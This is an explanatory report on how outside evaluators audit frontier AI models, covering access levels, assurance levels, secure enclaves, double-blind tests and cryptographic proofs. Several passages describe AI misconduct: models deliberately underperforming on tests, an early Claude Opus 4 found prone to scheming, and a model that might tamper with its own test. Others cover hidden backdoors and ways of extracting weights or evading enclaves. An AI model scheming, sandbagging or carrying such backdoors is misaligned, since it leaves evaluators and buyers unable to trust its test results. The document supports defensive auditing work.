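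The access an evaluator needs depends on the question they are trying to answer. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers. They found that insufficient access often limited the research, and that different fields needed very different kinds of access.

### Queries only

An evaluator with the same access as a customer sends test inputs to the model and records its answers. If the model catches 900 of 1,000 forged invoices, the evaluator can estimate its true catch rate at 90%, give or take about two percentage points. This is good evidence of the model's performance if the test forgeries resemble the ones the buyer receives.

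Queries are much worse at finding rare failures. Suppose an intruder has altered the model to approve anything with a certain repair firm's letterhead, which appears on one invoice in 100,000. A test with 10,000 random invoices would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem ((1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90). A skilled intruder could hide the change even better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to make a model misbehave only when an input carries a secret digital signature. As long as such signatures are secure, no practical number of queries will find an input that exposes the change.

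The evaluator also sees only the output of the whole system. If the system doesn't give instructions for forging an invoice, the model may be unable to produce them, or a separate filter may have blocked them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test versions without safeguards, to show what could happen if the safeguards failed.

With this kind of access, the evaluator reveals more than the supplier does. The supplier can read the test questions and train its next model on them, which would inflate that model's score. Brundage and colleagues want suppliers to promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without permission. Evaluators can also include distinctive text with the questions, which may later help them detect whether a model was trained on them.

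### Probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment before it produces one. An evaluator who sees these probabilities can tell whether the model rejected a forgery with 99% confidence or 51%, and can focus on the forgeries it almost accepted.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. It can reveal abilities a model has but does not show, including when it deliberately does badly on a test. If a model that refused to write hacking tools writes them expertly after training on a few dozen examples, it probably had the ability all along. The evaluator has to keep the training small, because a large amount could teach the model something new.

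Probabilities can also reveal part of the model. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W, which has one row for each word fragment in the vocabulary. The resulting scores determine the probabilities. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 fragments, but every set of scores is a combination of the same h columns of W. An outsider who collects more than h sets of scores can work out h by counting how many are linearly independent, and can then reconstruct W up to a change of coordinates.

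In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models this way for less than $20. The last layer alone is far from a usable copy, but the result helps explain why suppliers limit the probabilities they show to the public. A named evaluator under contract, whose queries the supplier can count, poses a smaller risk.

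### Supervised work on the weights

A supplier can let evaluators run their own software on the weights inside its offices or on its computers. The evaluators can watch the model's internal calculations and compute gradients, which measure how much each small change to an input would change the output. They can use these to calculate which changes to an invoice push the model most strongly towards approving it, instead of trying thousands of letterheads at random. They can also compute the hash of the weights and put it in their report.

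Nobody can yet work out everything a large model will do from its weights. Inspecting the code and weights could expose the signature-based backdoor, because the model has to contain the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has the weights, though only for some simple types of model.

The supplier's main risk is theft. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors use monitored computers or work on the supplier's premises, and they cite the "clean rooms" where companies planning a merger examine each other's secrets. These arrangements protect the supplier better than the evaluator, whose tests run on machines the supplier controls. Secure enclaves are one attempt to protect both sides.

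### Documents and staff

An auditor who can read internal documents and interview staff may discover that a supplier ran a test five times and published only the best result. Incident reports, records of computing use and minutes of release decisions can show whether the supplier followed its own rules. Examining the weights would not reveal this, but a thorough audit needs to examine them too, because no document would reveal the altered letterhead if the supplier didn't know about it.

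METR had this kind of access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator who could only query the models could hardly have checked that judgment.

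Documents can also expose secrets useful to competitors, such as training methods. An auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another without copying any files.

### Is querying a model enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators need more than the ability to query a model. An evaluator with the weights can run every test that query access allows, and many more. Guided searches find failures that random ones miss, and fine-tuning uncovers hidden abilities. An evaluator who can test the model and its filters separately will not mistake a good filter for a safe model. Access to the model's internals also helps the evaluator explain why a failure happened, which makes it easier to repair. Documents provide the context needed to choose good tests.

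Suppliers object on security grounds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Privacy law and export controls can also restrict what a supplier may show. Casper and colleagues answered that an evaluator does not need to take the weights away. The supplier can run the evaluator's calculations and return the results, or supervise the work on site, with a contract that sets penalties for leaks. These measures address the risk of stolen weights fairly well, but they do less to protect training methods, because evaluators will remember what they learned.

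Cost is a weaker objection for large suppliers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. Schoenfeld estimates that large American companies already pay about $900,000 a year extra for SOC audits. To recover the cost of a $600,000 audit, a supplier with 10,000 business customers would need $60 from each, while one with 40 customers would need $15,000 from each.

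The bank can still learn a lot about accuracy from queries alone. The argument for deeper access is strongest for failures that are rare or that somebody has hidden, including tampering with the weights.

### Four levels of assurance

Most auditors do not say how much they had to take on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

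| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; probabilities; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
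| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems; decision and incident records; some training data; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring equipment |
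| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | New methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report that they repeated the supplier's own tests and confirmed that the supplier followed its release procedure. A buyer learns more about the supplier from the second conclusion because it rests mainly on evidence that the auditor checked.

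In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in existing practice. They counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach it. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. They recommended AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

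The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that models with an AAL-2 audit fail less often than models with an AAL-1 audit. But a buyer can use the levels to ask a supplier what its evaluator was allowed to see.

Even an accurate audit can mislead a buyer who applies it too broadly. The auditor may have tested the supplier's best-known model while the buyer uses a cheaper version or one adapted for insurers. After the audit, the supplier may change a filter or connect the model to a new tool. An agent that can issue payments is riskier than a model that only sorts invoices, even if their weights are identical. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and want their conclusions to lapse automatically when the supplier makes an important change.

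Brundage and colleagues also set conditions for independence. Lead auditors should own no shares in the supplier, and audit firms should not depend heavily on one client. Staff who move between auditors and suppliers should wait before working on audits. Payment should never depend on the audit's result. By the end of 2026, they want progress towards ending direct payment of auditors by suppliers. A new oversight body would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

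*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes keeping auditing strictly separate from consulting. The AIUC-1 certificate does not clearly meet that standard, because AIUC helps applicants fix weaknesses before it tests them. Two of the paper's contributors work for AIUC.

### What evaluators do now

Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Evaluations usually covered a system at a single point in time, and suppliers often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back. System cards, the documents developers publish with new models, sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods.

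Some system cards report unwelcome findings. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version because it was so prone to scheming. Anthropic attributed the scheming largely to a fault it later corrected. The finding was valuable to Anthropic, but it concerned a version customers never received.

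The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) makes outside evaluation more routine. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test these models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified.

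After releasing a model, signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This is more access than a customer gets, but it does not have to include the weights. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate new models before release, according to CGTN (2026). A buyer may not be able to find out what standards those tests apply, since Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that the administration was keeping its framework private.

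METR has more access in its current work at Anthropic than most earlier evaluators had. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic requires evaluators to have no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. But Accenture agreed in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the model's reputation.

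*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

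These are good reasons not to treat METR as equivalent to a bank regulator, which can compel a bank to open its books. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which an evaluator concerned only with keeping its access would have avoided. One disagreement is limited evidence of its independence, particularly as the two agreed that the overall risk was low.

### The White House commitments

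More suppliers should soon have outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls over the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and a board committee that oversees the other three.

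On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee review by the same date.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. So a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors are also due to start a month before the companies must have minimum standards, so they may have little to audit against at first.

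The controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computer systems. These dangers matter to the bank, especially if it gives an AI agent access to its network. But an auditor could confirm that every control works without testing how well the model handles invoices.

### How much the buyer gets to read

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR may publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can still remove unpublished information from METR's reports. The first major one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.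 Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made these cuts and whether METR's findings relied on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, even though much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

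The other arrangements follow the same pattern. Under the EU code, a supplier sends its full safety report to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary if one is needed to address the risks. Under the White House accord, the external auditor reports to a committee of the supplier's board. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would receive a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

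Suppliers often share the list of tests and exceptions from a SOC 2 examination with a bank in confidence. A supplier could share a fuller version of a model evaluation in the same way. It might reasonably withhold its training methods, since they would not stay secret if shared with thousands of customers. But it could tell the bank which version the evaluator tested, what access the evaluator had, which tests the model failed and what the supplier changed afterwards, since little of this would help a rival build a better model.

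## How does a secure enclave test a secret model against secret questions?

Without a secure enclave, an outsider can test a secret model only if the supplier receives the questions or the evaluator receives the weights. Suppose a group of insurers has collected 1,000 invoices, some skilfully forged, to compare suppliers' models. A supplier could train its next model on the invoices if it received them, and the insurers could copy a model if they had its weights. With a secure enclave, the supplier and the insurers send the weights and invoices in encrypted form to a computer that neither side can look inside, and it releases only the score.

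The evaluator now usually takes the risk of exposing its secrets. *Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs to protect both sides' secrets, and that existing methods protect the evaluator's especially poorly. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights so that it could keep its test secret.

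A supplier that promises in a contract not to store the questions may still break that promise by accident, if a log of requests ends up in later training data. Trask and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 models by Xu and others (2024) as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the analysis's abstract reports substantial misuse of test data but gives no such fraction.

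### How an enclave hides data from the computer's owner

A customer who rents an ordinary computer has to trust its owner not to read what it processes, and not to run a different program from the one requested and return false results. An enclave aims to prevent the owner from doing either.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip uses them to derive a private signing key, which never leaves the chip. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

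When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, then destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk. The computer's owner can still copy the memory or remove the disk, but should get only scrambled data.

Early enclaves protected a single program and had little memory. Newer kinds, such as Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine, a section of a large computer that behaves like a separate one. They have room for language models, as Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues explain in *Attestable Audits* (2025).

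### How an outsider checks what is running

Encryption does not protect the invoices if the program inside the enclave sends them to the supplier, so the insurers need to know exactly which software is running before they upload anything.

The computer measures each layer of software as it loads, which means that it computes the layer's hash. The built-in software that starts the machine measures the operating system before handing over control. The operating system measures the next layer, and so on up to the program that runs the test. In a common scheme, the computer combines these hashes into a running value,

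mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Lᵢ)),

where Lᵢ is layer i and ‖ means joining two strings of characters. A change to any layer changes every later value, so the last one identifies the whole stack of software. The chip puts the measurements into a report and signs it. This signed report is the hardware attestation.

An old report could mislead the insurers. The supplier could run the correct software on Monday and save the report, then on Tuesday load a version that copies the invoices and show the insurers Monday's report. To prevent this, the insurers send a random number they have never used before, and the chip includes it in the report before signing. The insurers can then reject Monday's report because it lacks Tuesday's number.

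The supplier could also run the correct software on one machine, forward that machine's fresh report, and ask the insurers to send the invoices to another machine. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its report. If the insurers encrypt the invoices with that key, only the enclave described in the report can decrypt them.

The insurers now have a genuine and recent measurement, but to interpret it, they need to know what hash the right software should have. Programmers write software as human-readable source code, then convert it into a program that a computer can run. This conversion, called a build, often adds details such as the date, so two builds of the same source can have different hashes. A reproducible build removes those differences, so anyone can read the source, rebuild the program and check whether its hash matches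 the one in the report.

Without reproducible builds, the insurers would know that the enclave was running some fixed program, but not which one. Reproducible builds let them hire any specialist they trust to rebuild the program and compare its hash with the enclave's. Every honest specialist will get the same hash, so a single published mismatch would expose a substitution.

A correct measurement gives little protection if the measured software is insecure. If the operating system allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the chip has signed the report and change the test. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems that allow no remote login, keyboard or screen access and strictly limit outgoing messages. A flaw anywhere in the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly, could expose the invoices or the weights.

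Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers, because Intel and AMD keep that code secret. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since anyone who uses an enclave already relies on the manufacturer's signature. They add that every customer gets the same low-level code, so the computer's owner cannot give one victim a special version. The insurers can also refuse to use a chip if its version of this code is too old.

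### Three protocols for an audit

So far the enclave protects one customer from the computer's owner, but a test also has to protect the insurers and the supplier from each other. The textbook example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs whose is larger, deletes both and stops. One of them starts the program in an enclave, both check the signed report, and each then sends the program their net worth.

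*Attestable Audits* applies this idea to AI models in three protocols, called Prepare, Audit and Inference. Each begins with the enclave starting, creating its keys and publishing a signed report, which the participants check before they encrypt and upload their secrets.

Prepare is optional and helps with models that are too large for an enclave. The supplier uploads its full model, M. The enclave quantises it, storing each weight with fewer bits, to produce a smaller model, M_q. It publishes a signed record linking the hash of M to the hash of M_q, and returns M_q to the supplier encrypted. Anyone can verify that M_q came from M without seeing either model.

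Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a supplier could then have the small model audited and sell access to the full one, using the small model's score as a valid approximation of the full model's. The bank should be wary of this, because the record of where the small model came from does not show that the two models treat the same invoice alike.

In the Audit protocol, the auditor first agrees on a test program and a set of secret questions with a regulator. The supplier then uploads the model to the enclave, and the auditor uploads the program and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed compartment that stops the uploaded code from interfering with the measurements. The test produces one overall result, R, such as 892 correct answers out of 1,000. The enclave publishes R with a signed record that ties it to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and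 then shuts down. The record goes into a transparency log, a public register designed so that nobody can change an old entry without detection.

This record is meant to serve as an evaluation attestation. The paper's text includes the result, R, in what the chip signs, but in its pseudocode the chip signs only the hashes. A working version would have to sign R too, because otherwise someone could attach a better score to a genuine record.

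Releasing only a single score also limits what the auditor can learn about the weights. A whole number from 0 to 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,001). A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each contains 32 billion bits, so a dishonest auditor could not extract it through the score. More information leaks if the auditor receives every answer, and still more if the answers include probabilities, which Carlini and colleagues used to reconstruct part of a model.

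In the Inference protocol, which is for buyers, the enclave downloads the audit records and the supplier uploads its model. The enclave shuts down if the model's hash does not match the audit records. The bank then sends an encrypted invoice and receives an encrypted answer, with a signed record linking the answer to the model and its audit score. Each session starts in a new enclave with empty memory. The protocol would also protect the bank's files, because the supplier's staff could not read the invoices or medical letters that passed through.

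None of the protocols can force a test to finish. Whoever runs the computer can switch it off, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude such interference from the threats they consider. A supplier that expected a bad score could stop the test halfway. The auditor would know that the test had started, but the public log would contain no result.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta with published weights, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered multiple-choice questions, short summaries of documents, and prompts meant to provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same tests on ordinary processors without an enclave and on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models.

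| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores (same hourly price as the enclave) | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, no enclave, model at 16 bits per weight | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

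Running the model in the enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU ($5.80 / $0.12). The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave ($2.61 / $0.12). Adding the enclave multiplies that cost by 2.2, because Amazon's design requires a larger machine, part of which the enclave cannot use.

Most of the slowdown came from not using a GPU. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor, while the GPU was about 110 times as fast as the enclave.

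The extra time and expense would hardly matter if the insurers ran the test once a quarter. Suppose the model writes 200 tokens about each of their 1,000 invoices. The enclave would take about 30 hours and cost $11.60, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on the GPU. The enclave would be much less practical for the bank's daily work, since each answer would take nearly two minutes.

Judging by the scores, the enclave itself does not seem to change how the model performs. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so the differences among the three compressed versions could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 51.4% in the enclave and 58.9% on the GPU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could read at once. Replies in the wrong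 format account for part of the gap, since accuracy in the enclave rises to 57.4% when these are left out. A supplier that gave the bank a compressed model's score might therefore understate what the full model can do, or overstate it on another test.

The protocols worked in the prototype, which used a public model and public questions. Nobody had real secrets at stake, so the prototype could not show whether a supplier's security team would agree to upload its weights.

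### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, had already tried part of this on a GPU in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, and staff from Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the experiment in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an H100, the first Nvidia GPU to support this kind of protection.

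The experiment was mainly about how two organisations could agree on a computation. Each side first published a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could then write and try out the test program without seeing the real model or questions. Both sides had to review and approve the finished program before the enclave would run it. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed these steps.

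The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the time. People spent the rest preparing and approving the program. Participants found the technical detail excessive and wanted something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection. The researchers had also not yet found a way to hide the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) from the evaluator, and a supplier might want to keep that secret too.

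### Google's model and AVERI's questions

The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind announced it on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a non-profit run by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI tests, supplied the questions from its safety test, AILuminate.

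AVERI used questions from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU. Google sent in the weights, and AVERI sent in the encrypted questions. AVERI then decrypted the model's answers and graded them itself.

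The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test of the same model, using its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see either evaluator's questions or the model's answers to them.

The partners published a description of the method but no scores from either test. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures. *Double Blind Evals* also gives no hash of the weights, so a company that pays for Gemini could not match the model it uses to the one AVERI tested. The pilot is evidence that a large supplier will put a commercial model into an enclave for an outsider to test, but Gemini's customers learned nothing from it about how safe the model is.

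The choice of model also limits what the pilot shows about suppliers' willingness to take part. Google describes Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and it was about a year old at the time. Google had less to lose from a leak of Flash-Lite's weights than from a leak of the weights of its newest and largest model.

AVERI took no payment for the work. It accepts free use of models from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind, but refuses their money.

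### Approving code that nobody may read

The two millionaires could both read the whole program before sending in their numbers. Google and AVERI would find this harder, because each side's code may contain trade secrets. Google's code for running Gemini might reveal how the model works, and an evaluator's code might reveal how it grades answers. But if AVERI approves code it cannot read, the hidden part might copy AVERI's questions and send them to Google.

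Trask and colleagues solve this with an allow-list, an agreed list of permitted operations. A program can be broken down into elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. The supplier's secret is how it combines these operations, which themselves come from public software libraries. The supplier can hide part of its code while a checking program confirms that the hidden part uses only operations on the list.

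The list leaves out any operation that could send data over a network or save it somewhere from which it could leave the enclave. AVERI would then know that the hidden code, whatever the order of its steps, could add and multiply but could not send a message. An evaluator can hide its grading method in the same way, but its list must also leave out operations that could reveal the weights.

This design requires the supplier's model to use only operations from public libraries, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used Google's own versions of some operations. Trask and colleagues judged that replacing them would take too much engineering for a pilot. AVERI therefore could not inspect or restrict all of the code that handled its questions. Google told AVERI this in advance, and AVERI accepted it.

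### What AVERI had to take on trust

AVERI's ability to check the enclave in the pilot also fell short of the ideal. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements for the operating system the pilot used, and outsiders have validated Google's build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody else can produce an identical copy. AVERI could therefore compare the measurement with the value Google published, but could not derive that value independently from the source code.

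Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat a customer. Here, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test, from whom AVERI wanted to keep its questions secret. Intel and Nvidia made the chips, so Google did not control everything, but AVERI still had to trust Google in several places where the full design would not have required it.

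The technical paper supports the conclusion that Google could not have seen the evaluator's test prompts through the ordinary running of its service and would probably have had to build a way to see them. No evidence suggests that it built one. This conclusion is weaker than the claim by Isaac and colleagues that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Even so, the protection is better than sending Google the questions in readable form, because it rules out the most likely kind of leak, in which an engineer innocently reuses a log.

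Some of the gaps look fairly easy to close. According to the 2024 experiment's report, anyone could run the service that verifies an attestation, so AVERI could ask a third organisation to do it. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only public operations would be harder, and Google would have to repeat some of that work for each new model.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their method at less than 5%, but they cite a 2023 article by Nvidia, which sells the chip, and did not report a measurement of their own. Schnabl and colleagues had guessed that a finished version on GPUs might have an overhead as small as five times, which is still far more than 5%. Neither figure comes from testing a commercial model in an enclave, so a supplier that wants to know the overhead will have to measure it.

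Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing, as they had been in 2024. More companies may soon have a reason to standardise these agreements and reviews. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that such rules call for secure audits but give little detail on how to carry them out.

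### How enclaves fail

Researchers have broken the guarantees of enclaves several times. Schnabl and colleagues mention three types of weakness. An attacker may learn secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or the pattern of encrypted data in memory. An attacker who controls the rest of the machine may disrupt the enclave's work by interrupting it. An attacker may also make the processor use the wrong location for data it has stored. Some attacks require physical access to the computer.

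Chip makers have issued updates against some of these attacks. When an attack requires physical access, they usually reply that they did not design the product to withstand it, and that customers should choose a data centre with good physical security. Schnabl and colleagues, however, claim that their design resists even attackers with physical access, because the chip encrypts all of the enclave's memory. Given the attacks that have succeeded, that claim is hard to accept without qualification.

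The reply about data centres is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a reputable provider and mainly fears thieves. It is less reassuring when the two sides of a test distrust each other and one of them hosts the computer. A successful physical attack would expose the evaluator's questions if the supplier hosts the enclave, or the supplier's weights if the evaluator does. A neutral data centre would reduce the risk for both, if they could agree on one.

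A stolen signing key would be worse than a single leak, because someone who extracted it from one genuine chip could sign reports about software that had never run, including reports with invented test scores. The manufacturer can withdraw the chip's certificate, but only after it learns of the theft.

Software flaws are also a risk. The chip measures each program only when it loads, so if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running program, the measurement in the report stays the same. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could one day halt automatically if a very capable model tried to tamper with its own test. That would require the computer to keep measuring the software while it ran.

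Repeating the audit on several brands of chip reduces reliance on any single manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the score more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose there are three brands, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If the bank believes a score only when all three agree, the chance that an attacker could fake it is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But the weights and questions are now in all three enclaves, so the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A supplier would probably accept that risk for a small model but not for its best one.

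A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but for large models it is far slower than an enclave.

### Models that need many chips

Both demonstrations on an H100 used a model that fits on one GPU, but the largest models do not. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 H100s to hold the weights, plus memory for its calculations. With the weights compressed to 4 bits each, it would still need at least seven.

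When a model is spread over several GPUs, they constantly exchange partial results. The enclave has to cover all of them, encrypt the connections between them, and give the evaluator a report on each. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPU enclaves did not support this. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still listed it as the next milestone, and they plan to try clusters of H100s and newer B200s. According to the report on the 2024 experiment, the timing of messages between GPUs might also reveal something about the model, even if the messages themselves stay secret.

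For now, a supplier can offer an enclave test of a small model much more easily than a test of its largest model. Many buyers use small models for routine work because they are cheap, and a bank might well use one to sort invoices. If the bank pays for the large model, it should ask which model the evaluator tested in the enclave.

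## Can a cryptographic proof verify a test result without the weights?

Unlike an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The supplier runs the test on its own computers, keeps the weights there, and publishes each answer with a proof file. Anyone can run a program on that file to check that weights with the published hash, H(W), produced the answer.

In 2024, such proofs were practical only for very small models. Software published in November 2026 can produce them for a language model with 400 billion weights. A proof protects the weights, but it can't keep the insurers' invoices secret from the supplier, who has to see the questions to run the model on them.

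### Turning a model into equations

A model's calculation consists mostly of multiplications and additions. To prove an answer, software first rewrites the calculation as a set of equations, which cryptographers call an arithmetic circuit. The circuit takes the test question as a public input and the weights as secret inputs.

Suppose a fraud model has only two weights. Its inputs are a, the number of totals on an invoice that do not add up, and b, the number of years the insurer has dealt with the repair firm. It computes s = w₁a + w₂b and classifies the invoice as forged if s is 1 or more. The secret weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and the insurers publish four test cases.

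| Case | a | b | True answer | s (secret) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Forged | 5 | Forged |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | Genuine | −2 | Genuine |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Forged | 3 | Forged |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Forged | −1 | Genuine |

The model gets three of the four right. To prove this, the supplier also needs an equation for the comparison with 1. Let y be 1 if the model answers "forged" and 0 if it answers "genuine". The supplier must find three secret bits, each 0 or 1, for which

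y(s − 1) + (1 − y)(−s) = c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂.

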